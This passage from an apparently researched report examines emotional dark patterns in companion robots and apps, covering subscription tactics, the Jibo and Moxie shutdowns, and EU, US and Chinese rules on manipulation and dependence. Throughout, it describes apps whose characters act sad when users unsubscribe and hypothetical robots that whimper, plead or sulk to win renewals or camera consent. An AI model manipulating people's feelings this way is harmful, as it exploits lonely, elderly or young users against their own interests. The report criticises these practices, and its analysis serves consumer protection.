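The two studies are compatible if use and attachment fade at different rates. A family may rarely switch a robot on and still be upset to lose it. If so, a company can't judge attachment from activity logs, and some owners may keep paying for a robot they hardly use.

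No one knows how many owners become dependent. Berlinger (2026), a preprint about a companion robot for older people living alone, notes that long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, report a similar shortage of data on children.

### Paying to keep a companion

A robot that talks through software on remote servers costs its maker money for as long as it talks, so a subscription isn't suspicious in itself. MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026) describes four models from the Las Vegas company Realbotix, which promotes them as companions for lonely people and charges a subscription for interaction. Buyers need to know what will still work if the payments stop.

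The timing of the first subscription bill also matters. Embodied, a California company, announced its children's robot Moxie at $1,500, plus $60 a month after the first year, according to The Verge's *Moxie is a $1,500 robot for kids*. Including the first year's service may simply have made an expensive robot easier to sell, but it also meant that parents would not have to decide about the monthly fee until their child had known Moxie for a year.

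Davis (2026) tested a $700 robot pet for two weeks for *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review* and called it a fun toy "utterly ruined by subscription-locked features". The robot made Davis's child cry and led to a conversation about mortality.

*Promises, Promises* (Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) compares what makers promise with what buyers get for four robots priced from $139 to $800: Eilik, Miko 3, Moxie and Vector 2.0. The researchers bought the robots and collected 174 claims from packaging, manuals and product pages. They tested the 64 claims they could check by using the robots, and confirmed 63. They also analysed 168 customer reviews from 2024.

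The 98 percent success rate overstates how well the products work. The researchers deliberately judged claims generously, and they had to exclude every claim about Vector because their unit never worked. Eighteen Vector reviewers, more than 60 percent of the total, also couldn't use theirs at all, and some wrote that they missed the robot. The maker listed Vector as "sold out" on its page without mentioning the problem.

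Five reviewers, all Miko customers, complained about subscriptions, and two said the company kept billing them after they cancelled. One suspected that the confusion was "intentional to make it difficult to cancel". Five complaints are not many, and unhappy customers are more likely to write reviews. But Gunawan and colleagues themselves couldn't work out whether they had access to Miko's paid tier.

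The maker of Eilik, a desk toy robot, sells additional Eiliks as upgrades. It claims in its product materials that Eilik "loves to play with his own kind", and four of the 14 features listed early in the user guide require more than one robot. The claim is a mild appeal to pity because it suggests that an Eilik on its own might be lonely.

Gunawan and colleagues counted 50 claims that described a robot as if it were a person, and only one was about Moxie. Moxie nevertheless became the best-known case of children grieving for a robot, so restrained marketing doesn't prevent attachment. *Social robotics for children*, an analysis of 653 claims on manufacturers' websites, found that many other makers' sites implied that robots had inner lives, for example that they would love the child.

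### Selling the relationship on screens

Companion apps tie payment to the relationship more openly than most robots do, though robot makers may not copy these screen-based apps. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as a new customer would, first without paying and then with a subscription. They recorded 276 instances of dark patterns, of which 87 concerned information, 100 concerned the choices on offer and 89 fitted neither group. Annotators disagreed on 12 percent of the last group, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had gone too far.

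Some of the tactics used the character itself:

- Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, then showed an advertisement for an upgrade when the user tried to look at them.
- Replika displayed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacted happily when the user bought things for it.
- Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the relationship a level, and reaching higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

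All five apps also sold their own virtual currency, which makes it harder to track real spending and leaves users with small balances they can't spend elsewhere. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe, most of the characters acted sad or asked for an explanation.

Rauh and colleagues examined designs rather than users, so they can't say how much anyone paid because of these tactics. Their tests were also too short to show what happens after months of use, when attachment would matter most. Of the tactics they found, charging for memories might transfer best to robots, because a robot's memory of its owner is mostly what she has told it, and she can't get the same history from a competitor.

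### The end of Jibo

The home robot Jibo grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its maker launched it through the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. After another company acquired the business, owners learned that Jibo's servers would shut down, disabling many of its functions. In March 2019 the robot itself told owners that the servers would soon be turned off, thanked them for having it around and danced.

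The Verge reported that by June, Jibo owners were trying to save their robots and explain the loss to their children. Kenneth Williams, an owner in New York, hadn't cried but said that people expect the products they buy "to last forever". Yang and colleagues point out that people who mourned Jibo on social media knew it was a machine.

Jibo's speech was emotional, but it gave owners true information they needed and didn't ask them to buy or do anything. Whether a machine should deliver such news in the first person is debatable, since this invites owners to think of a server closure as a death. Gunawan and colleagues found Jibo still on sale when they were choosing robots in 2023, although its manufacturer had made it obsolete.

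### The end of Moxie

Embodied designed the robot Moxie to help children aged five to ten practise skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. By then the robot cost $799. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that Moxie needed a constant connection to a cloud AI system for its abilities to work.

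Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that Moxie would probably stop working "within days", though the company couldn't give a date. There would be no refunds, repairs or support staff. Families who had borrowed money to buy the robot would have to contact their lender. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to prioritise refunds for purchases made in the last 30 days, including holiday gifts. Embodied described the announcement as a courtesy because its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

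Embodied supplied a letter for the children from the "Global Robotics Lab", an organisation in Moxie's fictional world. Some parents were more direct. In a video described in CCCB Lab's *Technogrief*, a father tells his crying daughter that the company ran out of money, that somebody might buy it, and that she should play with Moxie as much as she can for now. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that several parents posted videos of such conversations.

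The closing notice said that Moxie could not run without the cloud. But within weeks, Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from their own home network. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned them to install an update on the robot first, because the company's servers would close by January 30. It offered no customer support and referred questions to Reddit and a TikTok video.

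Yang and colleagues call this damage control, because it left families to solve a technical problem the company had created. That seems a little harsh, since the failing company did give its customers a way to keep the robot. But this worked only if families heard about the update in time and had someone at home who could set it up.

A new company, Moxie Robots, has since bought the rights and offers to reactivate existing robots for $39 a month or $348 a year, after a three-day free trial. About 5 percent of them can't be paired in the normal way because they missed an update in 2022. The company received none of Embodied's customer data. This is good for privacy, but a child expecting an old friend will get a robot that looks the same and has no data about her.

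### Dark pattern or business failure

Moxie's shutdown was a business failure rather than a dark pattern, because Embodied gained nothing from the children's grief. It would be a dark pattern if a company switched off working robots to sell their owners a new model, since the company would be using the same grief for profit.

Embodied's earlier decisions are harder to classify. The company relied on the cloud, probably because a robot at that price couldn't run the software itself. OpenMoxie suggests that Embodied could have prepared a fallback while it still had the staff to support one. Its failure to do so looks more like an anti-pattern than a dark pattern.

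Selling the robot as a trusted companion without telling buyers that the terms allowed the service to end on any day comes closer to a dark pattern, because knowing this might have changed their minds. A reasonable defence is that a young company that warned every customer it might fail would probably fail sooner. The makers of Vector and Jibo have less of an excuse if they knew that a robot no longer worked properly and left its product page unchanged.

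The reactivation offer is harder to judge. Running Moxie costs money, the new company states its prices openly, and parents can cancel in the app. But after a three-day trial, a parent has to start paying or take the robot away from the child a second time. The company also lets owners jump the waiting list by telling friends and family about it. None of this shows that the company intends to exploit anyone. Parents could say no more easily if the trial were longer or a few basic functions kept working without payment.

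Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset about Moxie, then asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue. Participants blamed the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Slightly more opposed a duty to continue the service than supported one. Opponents mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependency. Support might be lower among people who hadn't just watched children crying.

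### Why attachment may be worth the risk

A robot that nobody could become attached to would avoid these problems but be a poor companion. Lonely people get comfort from company they care about, as the unpaid carers who talked to Pepper may have done. Longreads (2026), introducing a report by the journalist Sara Harrison, describes research suggesting that robots can help autistic and other neurodivergent children practise social skills, with a patience that tired parents and therapists can't always manage.

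Some makers present attachment as the purpose of the product. In *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*, Banino (2026) quotes Colin Angle, who unveiled the Familiar, as wanting machines that "build and sustain human connection". Banino also notes that people name their robot vacuum cleaners and mourn them when they break, so a rule against designing for attachment wouldn't prevent people from becoming attached.

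Taking away a bond can also do harm. Rauh and colleagues mention that Replika users were distressed when the company removed erotic roleplay from the chatbot. A regulator could cause similar distress by ordering a company to make its companion robot colder overnight, even if the robot should never have been so warm. A gradual change is probably kinder to people who are already attached, and someone other than the company should have a say in how it happens.

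### Planning the ending in advance

Designers usually put much more work into a robot's arrival than its departure. In *Designing for Exit* (2022), Björling and Riek argued that designers should plan how a robot will leave people's lives. In *Rip Moxie* (2026), Jonas, Tanaka and Su studied messages from Embodied, Moxie's maker, and users' reactions online. They concluded that the lack of a structured goodbye shifted the emotional and technical work to parents. They propose an "offboarding" experience to help people detach from the robot, just as onboarding encourages them to bond with it.

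The technical proposals are the most straightforward. Participants in Yang's survey suggested that basic functions should work without the internet, so that a robot could keep working after its maker closed. Gunawan and colleagues suggest that regulators might require backup arrangements for cloud services, and that rights to repair a robot need to come with tools ordinary owners can use. One Vector owner in their study got the robot working again with open-source software written by other people. Such a fallback would also help owners whose robot's maker is still in business, because basic functions would keep working after they cancelled a subscription.

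A companion can be designed to stop running. Pataranutaporn (2026) describes a cloud-shaped chatbot companion with a limited life, which the user knows about from the start. It helps people build skills for their other relationships. The idea comes from research on grief, which suggests that a clear ending is easier to accept than an ambiguous one. A planned ending might suit a robot that teaches a child to take turns, since the child should eventually stop needing it. It would suit Ruth much less, because she will keep needing company.

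A fixed lifespan would also be easy to abuse. A company could sell extensions as the last day approached, when the owner would find it hardest to refuse. To prevent this, the company would have to set the date and any renewal price before the sale, and keep the robot from mentioning either in its goodbye.

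## Regulation in the European Union, the United States and China

Almost no law in force mentions robots that plead or sulk. In the European Union and the United States, regulators would have to act against such robots under general rules on AI, unfair trading and personal data, each of which covers part of the problem. China has started to regulate emotional attachment to machines directly, but its most specific rules, on humanoid robots, are still only planned.

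### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decide something they otherwise would not have. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

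Under the EU AI Act, distorting a person's behaviour can be either the aim of a technique or its effect, and the preamble adds that no one needs to have intended the harm. This makes it easier to apply the Act to a robot that has learned from experience to whimper whenever its owner reaches for a coat. But the Act refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and the company could argue that no one built the whimper on purpose.

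Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury, and allow for effects that build up over time. But suppose a robot's simulated sulking gets an owner to accept a price rise of $15 a month that she would otherwise have refused. She loses $180 a year and some autonomy, which few courts would call significant harm. If 100,000 owners do the same, the company gains $18 million a year. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator may be able to add up the losses.

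Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires material distortion and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It might cover Ruth because she is 74. It would be harder to apply to a lonely man of 45, because loneliness isn't on the list.

One example in the guidelines is a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, in return for digital rewards and praise. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The toy is an easy case because it could seriously injure a child. A toy that looks dismayed when a child says goodbye is much less clearly covered by the ban, unless someone shows that it causes lasting harm.

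### Emotion recognition and disclosure

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore applies to a reading robot that infers boredom from a child's face in a classroom, but not to one that does so at home. Care homes are a difficult case because they are also workplaces. A robot there could probably legally infer the moods of residents but not of nurses, even though its camera records both.

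The Act also defines emotion recognition narrowly, as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The definition doesn't cover a robot that infers from Ruth's words alone that she is sad, or one that detects pain or tiredness, which the Act treats as physical states. Excluding physical states is sensible in dementia care, where detecting pain may be the best reason to have the software.

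Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, so it is subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Under the Act, these requirements were to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a furry robot that squeaks. This duty does little to address superficial state deception, because an owner can know that a robot is a machine and still respond to its apparent fear.

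Article 50 also requires anyone who deploys an emotion-recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. But private individuals don't count as deployers, so Ruth has no duty to warn her neighbour. The manufacturer might count as a deployer if it runs the software on its own servers. If the software runs entirely inside the robot, it is less clear who has to inform people.

### Consumer and data protection law in Europe

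The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is less specific than the AI Act, but it may be more useful against a robot designed to sulk. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that cause consumers to make commercial decisions they would not otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. When a practice foreseeably affects people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. A company that sells robots to people with dementia therefore can't defend a practice by arguing that it wouldn't have influenced most adults.

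The directive also blacklists certain practices as always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A robot that says it will shut down forever unless its owner renews makes a very similar appeal. This probably falls outside the wording, since a robot has no livelihood, but the directive also covers undue influence more generally. Another blacklisted practice is directly urging children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. A toy robot that tells a four-year-old to ask for a second robot so that it won't be lonely would very likely break this rule.

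The directive's main limit is that it covers only commercial decisions. Cancelling a subscription is clearly a commercial decision, but leaving a camera on or staying in the room for another game may not be, although Commission guidance from 2021 interprets the term broadly enough to include continuing to use an online service.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the personal data a robot collects or infers. If a company relies on consent to process this data, the consent must be informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Health data and biometric data used to identify someone get stronger protection. An emotion label such as "sad" gets this stronger protection only if it reveals a condition such as depression.

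European data protection authorities' guidelines on social media describe a dark pattern called "emotional steering", in which words or images make users feel safe, anxious or guilty in ways likely to lead them to act against their own privacy interests. The guidelines are about screens, but the underlying rules on consent apply to any company that handles personal data. A robot's drooping head could make consent less free in the same way.

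The EU's best-known rule on dark patterns doesn't apply to most robots. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. A platform, under the Act, stores information from its users and distributes it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. A robot that talks to one household isn't a platform, though the website that sold it may be.

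The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers connected products. Owners have a right to the data their products generate, and companies may not use manipulative interfaces to obstruct their choices about that data. If an owner asked for a copy of a robot's records and the robot begged her not to touch its memories, the company might well be breaking this rule. The rule wouldn't help her if the robot begged her to leave its camera on.

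### What the EU has proposed

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would address emotional dependence directly. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains that Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots accessible to minors. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards.

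Roeingh discusses chatbots, not robots, but the proposal may well cover a talking robot that presents itself as a child's friend, since it seems to be an AI companion in the ordinary sense. A robot pet that only purrs and trembles would be harder to include because it doesn't converse, even though a child may love it more.

The rule on memory would affect robots considerably. By default, a system could not use information from a minor's earlier interactions in later ones, except where safety requires it. The Commission reasons that lasting memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. The exception would help a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and talks to the system again the next day. For a robot, remembering may also include telling children apart. A robot that could not remember a six-year-old from one day to the next would be less likely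 to make her dependent on it, but it would also be a worse reading tutor.

Small and micro enterprises would not have to monitor their systems after release. This gap matters because a start-up can make a companion robot, and dependence is a harm that shows up only after months of use.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal before it becomes law, and they may change it substantially. The Digital Fairness Act is at an even earlier stage. The Commission plans to use it to update consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. Robot makers have no duties under the Act now and would not for some time, even if the proposal arrived on schedule.

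A new EU regulation on toy safety is in force, but toymakers don't have to comply until August 2030. It treats children's mental health as part of safety, which could matter for toys designed to upset children.

European law may also have a more basic gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) summarises an article by Hong Wu, of Oxford's law faculty, on AI companions in mental health. Wu argues that EU law relies on individual rights and product rules, while the harm develops inside a relationship. A user may be robust at first and become vulnerable through using the system. Wu proposes a "relational duty of care" that would be triggered by users' serious need and fall mainly on the company operating the application. The argument concerns conversational software, but it fits Ruth's case fairly well, since she could have cancelled her robot without much thought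 in the first month.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law on AI or on dark patterns. Its main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices and applies to robots as it does to other consumer products. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

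In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the best agency to protect people who buy and live with robots. It already regulated what companies tell customers, how they organise their work and how they design products, all of which Hartzog considered crucial for safe consumer robots. The FTC also tends to defer to industry standards and avoid sudden policy changes, which would give a young industry time to develop.

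Hartzog's argument works well for hidden state deception. If a company falsely says that its robot doesn't record, this is ordinary deception, and the robot's face makes no legal difference. In a 2023 case against Ring, which makes home security cameras, the FTC alleged that employees had watched customers' private videos and that the company had used footage to train its algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete certain material it had derived from the videos.

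Superficial state deception is harder to bring under Section 5. A robot that says it is frightened is making a false claim, but the company could reply that no reasonable adult would believe a toy. This defence is weaker for robots aimed at a particular group, such as children, which cause the most concern, because the FTC judges such practices by their effect on a reasonable member of that group. The defence still works when an adult gives in to the robot despite knowing that it feels nothing, since she has no false belief.

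An unfairness claim doesn't depend on what the owner believes, but it is hard to make when she could have said no. A regulator would have to show that a pleading robot takes away some of her freedom to refuse, and the experiment with Nao, in which most people switched the robot off anyway, wouldn't obviously prove that. The injury also has to be substantial, and the FTC has generally relied on lost money, exposed private data or risks to health and safety, not feelings of guilt.

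Subscriptions are easier to police because the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies that sell renewing subscriptions online to state the terms clearly, get express consent before charging and provide a simple way to cancel. If a robot kept pleading with an owner who was trying to cancel through it, the company would risk a complaint. The FTC adopted a stricter "click to cancel" rule, but a federal court struck it down in July 2025.

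The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. It acts case by case, generally after harm has occurred, and its priorities change with its leadership. The caution that Hartzog praised also means a robot maker may sell a questionable design for years before anyone objects.

### Children's data and state laws

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services directed at children under 13, including connected toys, to tell parents what data they collect and to get parents' consent before collecting it. Rule changes that most companies had to comply with by 22 April 2026 added voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns to the protected information. Companies also need separate consent before passing children's data to others, unless the service depends on sharing it.

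This law was the basis for the case against Apitor, whose robot toys came with an app that sent children's locations to another company. The suspended penalty would become due in full if the company had misrepresented its finances. The case was straightforward because Apitor had not told parents. If it had told them and they had agreed, the law would have offered little protection against a toy that used friendship to get more data from their children.

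California's privacy law has the most relevant definition of a dark pattern. It covers any user interface whose design substantially undermines people's autonomy, decisions or choices. The state's regulations add that the company's intent doesn't determine whether an interface is a dark pattern. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent.

A court could plausibly treat a robot's posture and voice as part of its user interface. But California often doesn't require companies to get consent. A company can generally collect an adult's data after giving notice, as long as the collection is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and the adult then has a right to stop the company from selling or sharing it. California's definition of dark patterns therefore applies in fewer situations than its wording suggests. Many small companies are also exempt.

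Illinois requires prior consent for some of the data robots use. A company must get a written release before it scans the geometry of someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 or more if it doesn't. Sony's American support pages say Aibo is not for sale in Illinois, apparently because of this law. The law protects people effectively, but it also means that Illinois residents can't choose to have a robot dog that recognises them.

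SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. A robot that asks a user about her sister and remembers the answer wouldn't qualify for this exemption, so the law probably covers it. The law doesn't cover Casio's Moflin robot because it can't talk.

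SB 243 imposes modest duties, however. An operator must disclose that the system is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, which will seldom happen with a robot on wheels. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law would not forbid a robot from begging a child to stay, even just after giving her that reminder.

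Legislators have also considered stronger measures. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, which proposed banning toys with companion chatbots for about four years to allow time to develop safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill in October 2025 because its limits on companion chatbots were so broad that they might have kept minors from using them at all. In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, proposed barring minors from using AI companions. It will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

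### Chinese rules on humanlike services

China's interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. *机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报, reports that five government bodies issued them jointly, including the internet regulator and the police ministry. The measures cover users' privacy, ethics reviews and the prevention of emotional dependence. They also bar minors from virtual partners, according to Entre Líneas' *¿Hacer match con un androide?* (2026), which draws on a CNN report.

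The measures concern services, so a company might argue that they don't apply to a robot because it is a product. Zhu Junchao, a lawyer interviewed by 胡 (2026) in *仿生机器人订单超预期，机器陪伴经济价值几何？*, doubts that this would work. If a robot contains a large language model, remembers its user's preferences, recognises emotions and offers comfort unprompted, Zhu thinks regulators would very probably treat it as a humanlike service and its body as only the carrier. A lifelike body may even make the robot more legally sensitive, because people could more easily confuse it with a person.

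That is one lawyer's reading, but a lot of money depends on it. UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, took 13,361 preorders for lifelike companion robots that do no housework and cost up to 990,000 yuan. Buyers still had to pay the balance in mid-July, so the preorders may overstate sales.

Zhang Li, a law professor who spoke to 法治日报, proposes limits that come close to a definition of emotional dark patterns. Zhang says companies should not use a person's illness or age to induce unreasonable spending or other decisions against their own interests, or design products to replace real social contact or encourage dependence. Zhang also rejects the excuse that the machine acted on its own, so the company would be responsible for the learned whimper.

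On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued guidelines on the ethics of robot research and development. They apply to intelligent robots of any shape. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry an easily identifiable marker and must not imitate people in ways that could cause mistaken identity. Developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

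The Xinhua reporter 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, describes Chinese ethics guidance for robots designed for emotional interaction or long-term companionship. Developers should assess how hard it will be for users to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. They may not make longer use or stronger attachment an optimisation goal. This addresses the problem earlier than a ban on particular behaviours would, because a robot that is not rewarded for keeping its owner at home is less likely to learn to whimper when the owner goes out.

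These are guidelines for developers, however, and leave much to the judgement of the companies and ethics committees that apply them. A company could also drop "attachment" from its goals and optimise for renewals instead, with much the same result.

### The proposed standard for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the ministry is asking for comments from 3 to 9 December on a project to write the standard. Much of the press coverage mistakenly calls this a draft standard. Nothing is binding yet, and a full text would normally go through its own consultation before the government adopted it.

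Xinhua describes the main contents:

- A humanoid has to keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is on.
- It may not induce users to become emotionally dependent, and the standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship.
- Users have to actively confirm intimate physical contact.
- One click turns off the robot's emotional mode.
- Companies need informed authorisation for data, automatic protection in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data. They have to delete data within set times and destroy it irreversibly when a robot is scrapped.
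- Each robot carries a unique code that nobody can alter.

The final standard may also include a rule on free access. Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) reports that basic safety and care functions should not be behind a paywall. The site took this from the German outlet heise, which took it from the BBC, while Xinhua mentions only "social fairness" in general. Such a rule could stop a company from turning off fall detection when a subscription lapses, but it might not protect a robot's memories of its owner, which may be what the owner is mainly paying for.

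The standard would be one of nine. The others include standards for electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and sensitive personal data (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The ministry argues that existing standards do not cover what makes humanoids different, such as their simulated emotions.

Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, singled out the rule on intimate contact because such contact has been largely absent from people's everyday encounters with AI. The reports don't define "intimate", which matters because close contact includes both hugs and help with washing, and a robot that asks for confirmation each time it steadies someone on the stairs would be impractical.

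The identification rule is also open to interpretation. A light on the chest and a spoken reminder every ten minutes could both count as continuous. The light would be unobtrusive but easy to forget. The spoken reminder could become very irritating, and Reeves and Nass's experiments suggest it might not change people's behaviour much.

A one-click switch is more promising because it removes the cue instead of explaining it. But some people hesitate to switch off a robot that objects. If the robot responded to the switch by asking whether it had done something wrong, it would give users another reason to feel guilty. A good standard would require the robot to change modes without comment and keep its practical functions running.

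According to Entre Líneas, three leading Chinese manufacturers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, helped draft the rules. Their knowledge of what the machines can do should make the rules more practical, but they also stand to benefit from lenient ones. UBTech sells lifelike companions, and Unitree makes the G1, which security researchers found sending data to outside servers without notifying its operator.

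The largest gap in the standard, as described, is that it covers only humanoids, so its prohibitions would not apply to a robot shaped like a plush seal. An industry ministry official said that China built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Modern Robotics, which cites the newspaper Global Times. But companion robots in homes are still more likely to look like small animals or cartoon characters.

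### Ruth's bedtime request under three regimes

Ruth's robot asks at bedtime whether it may leave its camera on, and it can sound plain, warm, hurt or frightened. Even the plain request may be unlawful in the EU. The robot tells Ruth everything relevant and lets her refuse, but her one answer covers two purposes, detecting a fall and training the company's software. Under the GDPR, consent isn't normally freely given if people can't agree to one purpose without the other. The robot should let Ruth accept fall detection without also allowing her footage to be used for training. The law is stricter here than the criteria for manipulation, and with good reason, because a company that bundles the two requests uses her fear of falling to get her consent to something unrelated.

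A warm voice would probably be lawful if the robot asked the two questions separately. The hurt and frightened requests both leave out the training, so Ruth's consent would not be informed and the company could not rely on it. The frightened plea is deceptive and may well change her decision, but under the AI Act a regulator would still have to show significant harm. That might be possible if strangers watched the footage, but difficult if only a computer processed it.

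In the United States, the FTC could treat the missing information as deceptive, and the Ring case suggests that it would take footage from a bedroom seriously. It could do much less about the trembling. If the robot told Ruth about the training and then sulked until she agreed, she would know the facts and hold no false belief that mattered, so federal law would probably give her no protection. California law would not count her agreement as consent if the sulking amounted to a dark pattern, but the company might not need her consent to collect the footage.

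In China, the result would depend partly on whether the robot was humanoid. If it was, and the government adopted the standard as described, automatic protection in private settings might stop the camera from filming her bedroom whatever she said, which would defeat all four requests. The protection might also disable fall detection at night, when she gets up in the dark and may need it most.

The science ministry's guidelines are a better fit for a robot of any shape. An expert quoted in 刘 (2026), *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, explains that developers should collect only the minimum data a function needs. The company doesn't need to keep a video of Ruth sleeping to detect her fall. The interim measures probably also cover the robot if it talks through a language model, but their focus on dependence is more relevant to a year of bedtime requests than to a single request.

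### Whether regulators can measure dependence

A ban on causing dependence needs a way to tell dependence from ordinary fondness. Roeingh points out that a child may confide in a companion and keep returning to it without obvious harm. The pattern over several months can look worrying even when each exchange looks innocent, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would still have to assess the risk before release, when no one has yet used the product long enough for such a pattern to appear.

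Language models can also become agreeable and empathic through training, without anyone adding a feature to make users attached, and Article 14 of the KIDS Act doesn't expressly address training. The phrase "excessive emotional companionship" in the Chinese plan is even vaguer. If a widower talks to a robot for three hours a day, whether that is excessive may depend on whether he is withdrawing from his friends or has none left.

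This objection is stronger against rules that depend on a user's state of mind than against rules about what the robot does. An inspector can say goodbye to a toy 50 times and count how often it objects, and can check whether the off switch works on the first press. The Chinese ban on optimising for attachment falls between these two kinds of rule, because inspectors would need access to the company's design documents and software but would not need a test for dependence.

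Rules about behaviour will miss some cases, because people become attached to robots that never plead. Children grieved for Moxie even though its marketing was restrained. But under a rule about behaviour, a company would at least know what it has to change, whereas a company told to avoid dependence might respond with a longer disclaimer.

### Whether the rules would deny comfort

The other main objection is that these rules may deprive people who have little company of something that helps them. Unpaid carers felt better after talking to Pepper, although the study had no comparison group, and some residents with dementia were calmer with a robot seal. A manufacturer worried about fines might respond to a vague ban by making its robot cold to everyone. Lonely people would lose the most, and they don't usually respond to week-long consultations.

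The Chinese ministry acknowledges that companionship has benefits, especially for older people, according to the BBC's Chinese service as cited by Modern Robotics. But China's marriage and birth rates are falling, and some researchers and internet users suspect that officials want to limit companionship partly to keep single life from becoming too comfortable, Entre Líneas reports. This is speculation, but if it were true, the state would be steering lonely people's feelings toward its own ends, which is uncomfortably close to what it accuses companies of doing.

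The proposed rules differ in how much comfort they could take away from users. An emotional off switch leaves the choice with the user, provided the user controls it. A ban on pleading at goodbye takes away very little, since few people want a robot that makes them feel guilty for leaving. Limits on memory take away more, because a companion that forgets yesterday's conversation can't ask how the hospital visit went. A cap on the total amount of companionship would be the hardest to defend for adults, because a regulator would be cutting off a user's comfort for the day without being able to offer her anyone else to talk to.

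## Design and testing methods that protect user choice

Laws leave most of the details to the people who build robots. A ban on emotional manipulation doesn't specify where to put a camera or how a robot should move its head when its owner says no. Designers have some fairly specific measures for such decisions, several of them inexpensive. The evidence for these measures is uneven, because researchers have often asked people what they think of them but have seldom tested whether they change what owners agree to.

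### Matching cues to real abilities

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposed five principles for home robots. Designers should collect as little data as possible, state why they collect it, limit its use, practise "honest anthropomorphism", and give people continuing feedback and a say in what the robot does. Honest anthropomorphism means that a robot's humanlike features match what it is doing. For example, if people take a robot's open eyes as a sign that it can see, it should stop seeing when its eyes are closed.

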